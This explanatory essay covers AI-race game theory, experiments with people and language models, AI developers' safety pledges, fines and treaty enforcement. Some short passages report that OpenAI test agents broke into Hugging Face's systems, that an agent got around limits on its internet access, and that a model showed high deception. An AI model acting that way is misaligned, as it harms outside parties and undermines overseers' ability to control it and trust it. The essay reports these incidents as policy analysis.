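A vote for a rule shows each player that the others want to cooperate, which matters a great deal to people who will cooperate if others do. But groups that vote for a rule may cooperate more simply because they contain more cooperative people. In "Institutions and Behavior" (2010), Pedro Dal Bó, Andrew Foster and Louis Putterman had a computer randomly override some votes so that they could compare similar voters under chosen and imposed rules. They found that a rule increased cooperation more when the players had chosen it.

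In "Economic Incentives and Social Preferences" (2012), Samuel Bowles and Sandra Polanía-Reyes reviewed 50 experiments and found both crowding out and, less often, its opposite, crowding in. They give four reasons why an incentive can change people's motives: it reveals something about whoever introduced it, it suggests what kind of situation people are in, it can make them feel controlled, and over time it can affect which values they learn. In one trust game from the review, an investor sent money to a partner, who decided how much to return. Investors who could have threatened a fine but chose not to got the most back, while those who threatened one got the least. The partner probably took the threat as a sign that the investor distrusted them or meant to take too large a share.

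This affects how large a fine must be. Suppose a developer gains 1.5 by skipping a precaution but also values cooperating with the others at *v*. It takes the precaution if *v* plus the expected fine is at least 1.5. Suppose an imposed fine halves *v*, while a fine the developers chose themselves leaves it unchanged.

| Expected fine | *v* = 1.8, fine imposed | *v* = 1.8, fine chosen | *v* = 1.2, fine imposed | *v* = 1.2, fine chosen |
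|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Careful | Careful | Careless | Careless |
| 0.5 | Careless | Careful | Careless | Careful |
| 1 | Careful | Careful | Careful | Careful |
| 1.5 | Careful | Careful | Careful | Careful |

The imposed fine of 0.5 is worse than no fine, because it makes the first developer careless and fails to deter the second. If the developers choose the same fine themselves, both are careful. A fine of 1 has the same effect whether it is imposed or chosen, and at 1.5 both would be careful even if they had no goodwill left. The risk that fines crowd out goodwill therefore matters mainly when fines are small or the enforcer misses most breaches.

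Ann Tenbrunsel and David Messick found a similar pattern in "Sanctioning Systems, Decision Frames, and Cooperation" (1999). Participants played managers in a polluting industry whose members had agreed to cut emissions. People facing a weak sanction cooperated less than people facing none, because they tended to see the choice as a business decision instead of an ethical one. A stronger sanction raised cooperation again, although people still saw the choice as a business decision.

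The pledges in Han and colleagues' race model have the advantage that teams choose whether to be bound by them, since only teams that sign can be punished for breaking them. But developers may choose a rule that is too weak to protect outsiders. A legislature could instead set the required level of safety and the severity of penalties, and give developers a say in how they meet the requirement, which would preserve some of the benefit of choice.

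### People in a simulated AI race

Experiments on AI races have so far tested the temptation to cut corners more than the effect of penalties. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), pairs of people recruited online played companies developing a technology. In each round, both chose between safe and unsafe development. Unsafe development was faster and had a higher immediate payoff, with speeds and round payoffs matching those in Han and colleagues' race model. After the fifth round, every round had a 20% chance of being the last. The company ahead at the end won 100 points, and tied companies split them.

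Players who won or tied risked losing everything, in proportion to how often they had made unsafe choices. For a player who was always unsafe, the risk was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the version of the game.

Before the experiment, Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that people would choose more safely when the maximum risk was higher, and that people's general attitude to risk would predict their choices. Neither prediction held. Unsafe choices were about as common when the maximum risk was 90% as when it was 60%.

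The rules of the game may explain part of this, because raising the maximum risk hardly reduces the temptation to get slightly ahead. In a nine-round race between two players who are always safe, each earns 9 from the rounds and half the prize, or 59 in total. A player who is unsafe once against such a rival wins the whole prize. Even at a maximum risk of 90%, one unsafe round carries only a 10% chance of losing everything, so the expected payoff rises to about 99. At a maximum of 60%, it is about 103.

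Later analyses, not planned in advance, found that a rival's behaviour mattered more. When the players were level and a participant had just played safe, the odds of an unsafe choice were about 1.8 times as high if the rival had just been unsafe. People were also more likely to be unsafe when they were behind, but the evidence for this is weaker, despite the paper's title. In the comparable cases the result was barely statistically significant, and it was no longer significant without players' first-round choices. Players who were behind also had little reason for caution, because they could not suffer a setback unless they caught up, whereas a real developer could cause a disaster from second place.

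The response to rivals fits public-goods experiments, in which many people cooperate only as long as others do. Since one unsafe choice tends to bring on another, this suggests that stopping the first breach could matter more than punishing later ones, but no one has tested this in the AI game. Fernández Domingos and Han list monitoring, liability and commitments among the things to add next, and Han and colleagues include experiments on the decisions of AI developers and regulators in their research agenda.

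### Language models as players

*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, August 2026) compared the people in that experiment with seven language models playing the same game. Over the first five rounds, people chose unsafe development 56% of the time. The models ranged from 17% for GPT-5-nano to 83% for Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, with Claude Sonnet 5 at 22%, Claude Opus 5 at 33% and GPT-5.4-nano at 54%.

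Similar averages could hide different behaviour. A clustering program found eleven common patterns of play. People showed all eleven, while every Claude Opus 5 game it analysed fell into one of two. The rival's last move was the best predictor of unsafe play for people and for Claude Sonnet 5. GPT-5-nano's choices depended more on how far ahead or behind it was, and those of two Gemini models depended more on the maximum risk.

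It is also unclear how well the models understood the game. Pham and colleagues gave a comprehension test to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model that was not one of the seven. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time, but correctly worked out the new state of the race after a move only 22% of the time and the expected payoff 17% of the time. In another test, its choices changed when the researchers told a different story about the same game. The larger models may have understood the game better, but plausible moves alone don't show that a model is reasoning about the race.

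Language models are therefore poor substitutes for company executives in tests of a penalty. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) adds that researchers can very easily try many combinations of models, prompts and settings, and may report chance patterns as real unless they commit to a plan beforehand. Pham and colleagues describe their findings as exploratory.

### From students to companies and states

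People other than students also punish unfairness. *Was altruism borne out of a universal willingness to punish?* (Jarrett, 2006) describes experiments by Joseph Henrich's team in several societies. Willingness to punish varied a lot, but in every society people were more likely to punish when the sharing was less equal. Still, in both these experiments and Fehr and Gächter's, individuals were playing for small amounts. Fehr and Gächter's students earned about $34 each, including a fee for turning up.

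A company does not feel guilt, although the people who run it may. It also has shareholders, lawyers and a budget for fines, so it may be quicker than a parent to treat a fine as a price. If companies have little goodwill to begin with, penalties cannot crowd out much of it, and strong penalties are more necessary. A halt is harder to treat as a price than a fine is, because a company cannot pay to continue.

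Employees' goodwill may matter most. Engineers who report a worrying test result often do so because they think it is right, and a company fined for every bad result has a reason to discourage them. Regulators could avoid this by penalising concealment and skipped tests, but not honest reports of problems. Employees would also learn from such penalties that reporting is part of their job. This is an inference from the experiments, none of which tested employees of AI companies.

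Managers and ministers also change. A student who votes for a rule plays under it minutes later, but a government may inherit an agreement that it campaigned against. The extra willingness to cooperate that comes from having chosen a rule may be lost after an election or a change of chief executive, so a long agreement needs penalties that work without it.

Punishment is harder for states than in laboratory experiments, where it is cheap and its targets usually cannot retaliate. A government that restricts trade with a large rival may lose nearly as much as the rival does and then face retaliation. States choose their treaties, which should help to preserve goodwill. But a government will weigh the cost to its own economy before it punishes another state, whereas the students in the experiments were often angry enough to pay to punish each other.

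## How AI developers' pledges have held up

Experiments with students playing for small sums can only suggest how companies with billions at stake will behave, but AI developers have made several sets of joint, voluntary safety promises since 2023, and researchers have checked whether they kept some of them. People who favour compulsory rules expect competition to weaken such promises. The record partly supports them, but many of the broken promises would have been so easy to keep that competition can't be the main reason they were broken.

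### Promises to the White House

In July 2023, seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight commitments to the Biden White House. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. Among other things, they promised to test their models for dangerous behaviour, share information about risks with governments and each other, protect their model weights from theft, and report publicly on what their models could and couldn't do. The commitments were to last until regulations on the same issues came into force, but nobody had the job of checking whether the companies kept them.

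In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions. Two of them separately answered all 30 for each of the 16 companies, counting only evidence the company itself had published by the end of 2024. They agreed on 76% of the answers, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion.

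The 16 companies scored 53% on average. OpenAI scored 83%, Anthropic 80% and Google 77%, while Apple came last with 13%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for safe AI development, averaged 74%, and the other ten companies averaged 41%.

| Promise | Average score |
|---|---|
| Report what models can do | 100% |
| Share information with other companies | 56% |
| Encourage outsiders to report flaws | 34% |
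| Protect model weights | 17% |
| Share information with governments | 13% |
| Help citizens understand AI | 0% |

Companies were best at keeping promises that also helped them sell products. All 16 described their models' capabilities, but only OpenAI and Anthropic had agreed to give the US government access to their models for risk assessments.

Some of these scores are probably too low, because a zero only means that the researchers found no public evidence, and a company that guards its weights well has good reason not to publish how. Wang and colleagues also give the average for weight protection as 17% in one place and 22.9% in another. Since eleven companies scored zero and none scored above two thirds, the average can't be higher than 21%, so 17% is more likely to be right.

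Other scores are generous because the researchers gave credit for a constructive step even if the company was also doing something that undermined it. They also couldn't compare what the companies did with what they would have done without the promises. The 53% therefore measures how much companies visibly did, and some may have done it anyway.

### Safety frameworks after Seoul

Sixteen companies made more demanding promises at an AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, in the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Four more joined later. According to the law firm Freshfields, each company promised to publish a safety framework with thresholds above which it considered a risk intolerable. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) quotes the strongest promise, "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if the company could not keep risks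 below its thresholds.

The frameworks were due by the Paris summit in February 2025. That month, the watchdog The Midas Project reported that most of the original 16 signatories, including Meta, Mistral and xAI, had not fully kept the promise, according to Journal of Cyber Policy's *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short* (2025). Late in 2025, eight of the 20 signatories still had no framework for severe risks. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six that had published none: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. Of the other two, IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had covered only AI that runs on its devices.

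Writing a framework takes a few people a few months at most, and it doesn't slow a company's research unless the company follows it. Competition is therefore a poor explanation for why some companies haven't written one. A likelier explanation is that they lost nothing by missing the deadline.

Twelve companies published safety frameworks. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored these against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% (Cohere) to 34% (Anthropic), with a median of 18%. Low scores are partly to be expected in a young field. But a company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54%, so most could score far higher without inventing new practices.

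The vague wording matters more than the overall scores. Most of the companies used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for decisions as serious as pausing development, and it was unclear who would make them. If a company has only promised to consider a pause, nobody can show that it broke its promise by continuing development. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. Some had also weakened their commitments in later versions without clearly explaining why.

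Even a clear safety framework only works if the company follows it. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) argues that outsiders often can't tell whether companies do, and recommends independent reviews. Anthropic and G42, a company in the United Arab Emirates, had already promised to commission such reviews.

Seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, signed a separate set of AI Safety Commitments in December 2024. In *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*, Singer (2025) thought the Seoul commitments had directly inspired these, because the two sets were so similar, sometimes word for word. The companies promised to test for severe threats, be open about their models' abilities and limits, and set up teams responsible for safety. *Towards Frontier Safety Policies Plus* (2025) quotes a further promise to define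 "realistic safety risk baselines".

None of the assessments above covers these promises, so there is little evidence on whether the seventeen companies kept them. The closest evidence is discouraging, since the three Chinese companies that signed the Seoul commitments, 01.AI, MiniMax and Zhipu, all lacked a framework.

### A promise to stop

A promise to stop developing a model is a much better test of whether pledges survive competition, because a company that keeps it could lose its place in the market. Anthropic published the first safety framework of this kind, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. In it, the company promised to pause development if it did not have adequate safeguards. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 and dropped that promise. Semafor reported at the time that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

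Anthropic's stated reason was that stopping alone would not make the world safer while its rivals carried on. It made a similar argument in June, when co-founder Jack Clark and Marina Favaro, the head of its research institute, proposed a coordinated pause. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), they wanted developers to be able to verify that rivals around the world had stopped or slowed down.

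This reasoning is sound but incomplete, and it is consistent with Fudenberg and Koh's model when the firms are level. But critics saw the change as a retreat, and the newsletter Transformer called it "the end of voluntary pauses". Two months earlier, Stelling and colleagues had warned that companies could lower their standards together if they measured risk relative to their competitors.

Anthropic's condition has a serious flaw. If two companies have equally capable models and each will pause only when it has a significant lead, neither will pause, however dangerous the models are. Each could instead promise to pause if the other does, which would work in an assurance game as long as each could check that the other had paused. The coordinated pause that Anthropic proposed in June is closer to this.

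Anthropic also made the Seoul promise not to develop a model with intolerable risks. That promise has no exception for companies without a lead over their competitors, but each company sets its own risk thresholds and can avoid breaking the promise by raising them. Anthropic says it gave up its stricter promise because of competition.

### Asking for a way to slow down together

If no developer will stop alone, they need a way to coordinate. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of frontier AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a short statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for controlling the pace of automated AI research. The signatories included Dario Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, and senior researchers at Meta and Google DeepMind, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination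 to pace automated research*.

The statement did not ask for a pause. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, told Fortune (2026) that they wanted the option of slowing down later, with support from a third party. The signatories disagreed about what they were asking for. John Schulman of Thinking Machines wanted companies to design the mechanisms voluntarily before the government stepped in. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing might do more harm than good, but preferred a planned approach to a panicked one.

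The statement did not bind its signers to anything, so it is weak evidence of what companies will do. It may still have made each company slightly more confident that people at its rivals wanted to slow down.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposed something more specific that September. Two developments had changed his mind about the pace of progress. AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors, and in July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. He thought an extra year or two, if developers used it to improve alignment, could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. His plan has three steps:

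1. Each frontier developer lets in embedded evaluators, who check whether it follows its own safety practices, report incidents, and examine how it trains its models.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law makes this difficult.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

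Anthropic committed to the first step immediately, without waiting for its rivals. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match it, and Elon Musk replied that "Dario is right". Neither man endorsed the whole plan, as Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out. In a passage quoted by The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, Amodei also urged companies to set standards together while laws were still on the way.

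Anthropic began the first step within about a month. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, six METR employees received company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They could not access customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings about risks and incidents. It can require narrow redactions, but METR can object to them publicly.

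The promise of employee-like access became narrower in practice. Anthropic and OpenAI at first sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, and they still choose the evaluators. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access than METR. The biosecurity group SecureBio, for example, needs Anthropic's approval to publish. The blogger Zvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, concluded that the promise had "not entirely survived contact with reality", because companies have intellectual property to protect.

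There are also very few evaluators. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, the security specialist Jacob Krell says that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab", and notes that large banks have whole teams of resident examiners. He still prefers having six evaluators to having none. Anthropic has done more here than most companies did after Seoul, and before any law required it.

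### Restraint that cost something

In the second half of 2026, the two leading developers also held back work they wanted to do. By OpenAI's account, it paused some training for two weeks in August and kept its largest planned training run on hold until the end of that month. In September it stopped other training and tool use by its most capable models, after an agent got around limits on its internet access. Anthropic suspended some of its riskier training for several weeks in the summer.

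OpenAI also halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra on 28 September because its researchers had raised safety concerns, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. Sanger (2026) goes further, reporting that OpenAI ended work on the model, which had shown high levels of what the company called deception.

On 30 November, Anthropic announced a delay to its next model, moving the start of pretraining from November to at least January. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that dozens of engineers had moved from capabilities work to safety and security, and that more than 100 other employees were following. Smaller research projects continued, so Anthropic did not lose the full six weeks of progress. Amodei said the company would extend the delay if safety and security had not improved enough by January.

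Self-interest explains much of this restraint. OpenAI paused after its agents had attacked outsiders, and another incident could have brought lawsuits and driven customers away. A model that deceives its users is also a bad product. The two companies could also wait without much risk. Alberto thinks others will find it hard to catch up with them, so each risked losing ground mainly to the other, which was holding back some of its own work.

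Fear of regulation is a weaker explanation. If companies were holding back to prevent a law, they should have held back more when a law seemed more likely. But Anthropic announced its longest delay in November, after President Trump had rejected Amodei's call for a slowdown in September. In the same essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) asked for a law that would require risk assessments, independent testing, embedded evaluators, limits on how fast AI can improve itself, and a slower frontier. He also opposed most attempts to stop American states from passing stricter rules of their own. A company may ask for a law to shape one it expects, but that is different from trying to prevent one.

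Conscience is hard to separate from self-interest, because employees who care about safety can leave for a rival. Amodei says he uses this deliberately. When a recruit chooses Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. After a few recruits do this, he says, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. This is his own account, and other companies might describe it differently. But if he is right, managers may act responsibly because their staff care about safety, even if the managers themselves do not.

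The November delay is the best evidence that conscience played a part. Amodei said no safety incident had caused it, and he announced it eleven days after Anthropic's shares began trading, when the company had already raised $81 billion and risked disappointing its new shareholders. His September essay is weaker evidence because it appeared before the listing. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objected that the company that was winning the race and about to sell shares should not be trusted to police itself, even if its chief executive was sincere.

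Anthropic now waits 14 days before using a new frontier model to help build the next one. UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026) notes that Amodei, the company's chief executive, recommends 60 to 90 days. UNN attributes the difference to pressure from investors. Anthropic may lengthen the wait later, but a short wait is roughly what one would expect from a company that is worried about both the danger and its rivals.

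These pauses lasted weeks, and neither company lost its position at the frontier because of them. They show that competition doesn't prevent all restraint, but nobody has yet seen a leading developer keep a promise when doing so would leave it permanently behind.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, named after the term Trump prefers to "artificial intelligence". Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports that the heads of Microsoft and AMD attended the meeting but did not sign.

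*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control. Each company is to monitor its models during training and deployment, including for dangerous biological, chemical and hacking abilities. An internal team checks that the monitoring works, and an outside auditor or evaluator checks it independently. A committee of independent board members receives their reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

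The accord has no penalties, and companies don't have to publish the results of their audits, as PYMNTS points out. Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that the accord specifies no common auditor or testing method. Trump called it "morally binding" and said the companies would be "policing each other", but none of the four layers lets one company inspect another. The accord therefore resembles the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme much more than the nuclear industry's inspections, which a regulator backed.

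Sanger compares the accord with the promises many of the same companies made in 2023. Ben Buchanan, who helped write those promises, told him that the Biden administration knew they would not be enough, so it followed them with an executive order. David Sacks thought the new accord was far better than waiting years for an international agreement that would probably never happen. Sanger also reports that the companies agreed to embed outside experts with the power to raise the alarm, but the text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) only requires them to work with an "independent external auditor or evaluator", who might visit once a year.

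On 3 December, administration officials met the companies and set some deadlines, which CNA (2026) reports:

| Deadline | What the companies agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team, hire an external auditor, and announce a process for putting internal controls in place |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum standards for internal controls in place |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance |

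The deadlines improve on the 2023 commitments because anyone can ask in January whether a company has hired its auditor. But a company can meet every deadline without delaying a model, and the auditor's findings and the company's response can remain private.

### How a promise acquires legal force

The signatories accepted that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". Several governments have already done this with safety frameworks. Under the European Union's AI Act, developers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risks have legal duties, and they can show that they meet them by signing a code of practice. Stelling and colleagues explain that developers that sign the code must give the EU's AI Office a framework that meets set criteria. Signing is optional, but Meta, which refused to sign in 2025, still has to comply with the Act. The maximum fine is 3%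 of a developer's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish their frameworks, including how they manage risks from models they use only internally. A developer can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, though what counts as a violation is still unclear. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, allows fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Illinois has also passed a law on frontier developers.

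For a developer with revenue of $50 billion a year, these maximum fines look very different:

| Maximum fine | Share of annual revenue | Time needed to earn it |
|---|---|---|
| California: $1 million | 0.002% | About 10 minutes |
| New York, later violations: $3 million | 0.006% | About half an hour |
| European Union: $1.5 billion | 3% | About 11 days |

Suppose the developer would gain $500 million by skipping a promised test and releasing a model early. California would have to prove more than 500 separate violations before its fines outweighed the gain. The European fine would deter the developer if it believed its chance of paying the maximum was above one in three.

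Even the European fine may be too small for a fast-growing company, because the limit depends on turnover in the previous financial year. If the developer's revenue that year was only $15 billion, the fine could be at most $450 million, and the developer would still gain more than it paid. The state fines are so small that they can only work by attracting publicity or by giving customers and legislators proof that the company broke its word.

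The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can also treat a broken public promise as deception if the promise was likely to influence customers. It usually cannot fine a company for a first deception of this kind, but it can obtain an order and seek penalties if the company violates that order. Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion in 2019 after the FTC accused it of violating an earlier order on privacy. A promise to pause training may be harder to enforce this way, since few customers choose a chatbot for that reason. Shareholders are more likely to care. Now that Anthropic is listed, its shareholders can sue if a false statement about safety misled them and cost them money.

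Penalties for broken promises also give companies a reason to promise less. In Han and colleagues' race model, every team that signs makes the same promise, but AI developers mostly write their own. Zvi complains that Anthropic wrote one framework to satisfy California's law and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as, in effect, the one it uses "for real". A developer that might be fined for breaking a precise promise can replace it with a vague one, and the public then learns less than it did when the promise was voluntary.

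Legislators can prevent this by setting the minimum content of a framework themselves, as the European code does, and leaving companies free to promise more. They could also give a regulator the power to stop a release. Amodei's November proposals include such a power for models that prove too dangerous in testing. In the essay, he wrote that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution".

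## Agreements between countries without a world government: ozone, climate and AI

A legislature can give a developer's promise legal force, but only within its own territory. No authority can do this for an agreement between the United States and China, so the agreement has to be self-enforcing. Economists have worked out when this is possible, mostly for environmental treaties.

### How many countries will join

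Barrett (1998), in *A Theory of International Cooperation*, models a treaty in two steps. Countries first decide whether to join. The members then choose whatever is best for them as a group, while each outsider does what is best for itself.

Suppose the six players in the prisoner's dilemma are countries instead of developers. A country that takes a precaution still loses 2.5, and each of the six countries gains 1. If *k* countries join an agreement and take the precaution, each member gets *k* − 2.5. Two members would lose 0.5 each, so they would not go ahead. Three members would get 0.5 each, and the three outsiders would get 3 each without taking the precaution.

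This group of three is stable. If one member leaves, the precaution is no longer worthwhile for the other two, so they stop taking it, and the country that left gets 0 instead of 0.5. If an outsider joins, it gets 1.5 instead of 3. The six countries together get 10.5, half of the 21 they would get if everyone joined.

In general, the stable number of members is the smallest whole number above the cost divided by the benefit to each country. A more expensive precaution therefore attracts more members:

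| Cost of the precaution | Stable number of members | Total gain with those members | Total gain if all six joined |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 2 | 9 | 27 |
| 2.5 | 3 | 10.5 | 21 |
| 3.5 | 4 | 10 | 15 |
| 4.5 | 5 | 7.5 | 9 |
| 5.5 | 6 | 3 | 3 |

All six countries join only when there is little to gain. Each member stays because the others would stop cooperating if it left, and they would stop only if cooperation was barely worthwhile for them. Barrett concludes that a treaty can sustain full cooperation among the world's 200 or so countries only when they don't need it much. In a standard climate model described in Harstad's *On International Cooperation* (2024), at most three countries join.

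Repeated play seemed more promising, because the threat of permanent retaliation could keep six selfish developers careful. Barrett objects that countries can always meet and renegotiate. After one cheats, the other five are supposed to stop cooperating forever, but they would all do better to forgive the cheat and start again, and the cheat knows this.

A milder punishment would make the cheat take the precaution for one round while the other five countries don't. Each of the five would get 1 in that round, compared with 3.5 if they forgave the cheat, so they would still rather forgive. With only three countries in the world, which is again the limit, the two victims would each get 1 by punishing and 0.5 by forgiving, so they would carry out the threat.

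### Making it costly to stay out

Now suppose that a country that stays out loses 1.5, perhaps through reduced trade. When there are three members, an outsider gets 3 − 1.5 = 1.5, the same as it would get by joining. Barrett assumes that countries join if doing so leaves them no worse off, and a penalty above 1.5 would make joining the better choice. The fifth and sixth countries face the same choice, so all six join, each gets 3.5, and no country is penalized.

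If the penalty is a refusal to trade, it grows with the treaty, because an outsider loses another market each time a country joins. Suppose each member's refusal costs an outsider 0.5:

| Members so far | An outsider that joins gets | An outsider gets, with no penalty | An outsider gets, if members refuse to trade |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.5 | 3 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 2.5 | 4 | 2 |
| 5 | 3.5 | 5 | 2.5 |

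The tipping point is three members. After that, each new member gives the rest a stronger reason to join. *Earth stewardship* describes this kind of change as turning a prisoner's dilemma into a coordination problem.

Many treaties have a minimum-participation clause, which means the treaty takes effect only after a set number of countries have ratified it. With a minimum of three, no country has to take the precaution alone or with a single partner. A minimum of six, like the developers' pledge that was binding only if all six signed, is meant to stop any country from refusing and still benefiting. But if one country did refuse, the other five would still gain by going ahead without it, so they would probably change the clause. Barrett notes that most treaties end up with more members than the minimum, which suggests that the clause mainly helps countries start together.

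A penalty also has to be worth imposing. Suppose five countries have joined, and each loses 0.3 by refusing to trade with the sixth. If the sixth still doesn't join, they lose 0.3 each without gaining anything, so it may expect them to give in. But if open trade would let dangerous work move to the sixth country, and each member would lose 0.5 as a result, then refusing to trade leaves each member 0.2 better off even if the sixth never joins, which makes the threat credible.

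Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, gives an example of a credible threat. In 2002 the United States imposed tariffs on imported steel, which the World Trade Organization (WTO) ruled illegal. WTO rules allowed the European Union to retaliate, and the EU planned tariffs on politically sensitive goods such as Florida citrus fruit, starting less than a year before a presidential election. President Bush lifted the steel tariffs just before the EU tariffs were due to start.

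Retaliation works well in trade because it can hit only the offender. A country that responds to a broken climate treaty by polluting more hurts everyone, itself included, and so does a country that responds to a broken AI treaty by dropping its own precautions. Both kinds of treaty therefore need penalties in some other area, such as trade.

### Do countries keep their promises, or promise little?

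Countries mostly comply with the treaties they join, although few treaties threaten penalties. In *The New Sovereignty* (1995), the legal scholars Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes argued that most breaches are not deliberate. The rules may be unclear, or a government may lack the money, expertise or control over its own industries to follow them. They recommended clearer rules, regular reporting and technical help. They thought that countries rarely used sanctions and that sanctions would probably fail.

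The political scientists George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argued in "Is the Good News About Compliance Good News About Cooperation?" (1996) that countries may comply with treaties because the treaties require so little. A government can easily keep a promise to do what it would have done anyway. If a treaty requires it to change more, it has more reason to cheat, so in their view the treaty needs stronger enforcement. The 1992 United Nations climate convention fits this argument. According to Barrett, nearly every country had joined by 2008 and compliance was perfect, but the convention did not require any country to cut emissions.

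In his 1998 paper, Barrett examined the dispute by assuming that every country keeps every treaty it joins. The stable group in the example still has three members, because no rule of international law obliges a country to join. He also found that a penalty large enough to stop countries from leaving is also enough to stop them from cheating, since the worst a cheating member can do is behave like an outsider. Getting countries to join is therefore the harder problem, at least if everyone can see what the others do. Harstad points out that a country that cheats, unlike one that openly refuses to join, can benefit from the others' cooperation until they notice.

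Both sides of this debate are relevant to AI. A country with no qualified evaluators may break a testing agreement without meaning to, and in that case help would do more good than a fine. But a high compliance rate would not be reassuring if governments had promised only to "consider" pausing, as many developers did in their safety frameworks.

### Why the ozone treaty worked

The Montreal Protocol is the best example of a demanding treaty that almost every country joined. It restricts chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) and other chemicals that damage the ozone layer, which protects people from ultraviolet radiation. Twenty-four countries negotiated it in 1987, and every member of the United Nations later ratified it, according to *Accounting for unintended consequences of resource policy*. Developed countries phased out CFCs by 1995, and the rest of the world did so by 2010.

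The treaty banned trade between members and non-members in these chemicals and in products containing them. As more countries joined, the market open to outsiders shrank until those outsiders had little choice but to join too, according to Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail*. The threat to restrict trade was credible because the ban also stopped production from moving to non-members. Barrett says members never had to carry it out.

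Poorer countries had to reach the same final limits but got later deadlines. From 1990, rich countries also paid poorer countries' compliance costs through a Multilateral Fund, which had received $2.27 billion by July 2007. The companies that made CFCs also had a reason to support the treaty, because as it closed their old markets it created new ones for substitutes, which they were best placed to make.

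But ozone was an unusually easy case. Barrett found that the benefits of a ban were so much larger than its costs that every industrial country would have wanted one even if no other country acted. *On the preconditions for large-scale collective action* adds that scientists agreed on the causes of the harm and that it was easy to explain, since people understood the risk of skin cancer. The trade ban and the payments mainly had to bring in poorer countries and keep production from moving, not persuade a great power to give up something it badly wanted.

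### Kyoto and Paris

The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 required industrial countries to cut their greenhouse gas emissions by about 5% on average for 2008 to 2012. The United States never ratified it. China and India joined, but the protocol did not limit their emissions, and Russia's limit was far above its actual emissions. Canada accepted a real limit, but its emissions were 30% above the target in 2005, and it later withdrew.

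The Kyoto Protocol's penalty for exceeding an emission limit was almost useless. A country that exceeded its limit by 100 tonnes had to cut an extra 130 tonnes in the next period. But each country had to agree to its own next limit, so it could insist on one 130 tonnes looser, or accept the limit and break it again. Other members could also suspend an offender from trading emission permits. That would have changed the price of permits and hurt some of the countries that had complied, so members might well have refused.

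After the United States pulled out of the Kyoto Protocol, Canada and Japan demanded generous credit for their forests as a condition of ratifying. The treaty gained members as a result, but it achieved less. Barrett argues that a climate treaty has to attract members, make them comply and require large cuts, and that doing better at one of these often makes another worse.

Under the 2015 Paris Agreement, each country writes its own pledge and the others review it. Almost every country joined, though the United States left in 2020, rejoined in 2021 and announced in 2025 that it would leave again.

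| | Montreal | Kyoto | Paris |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has to act | Every member, poorer ones later | Industrial countries | Every member, as it chooses |
| Cost of staying out | Loss of trade in the chemicals | None | None |
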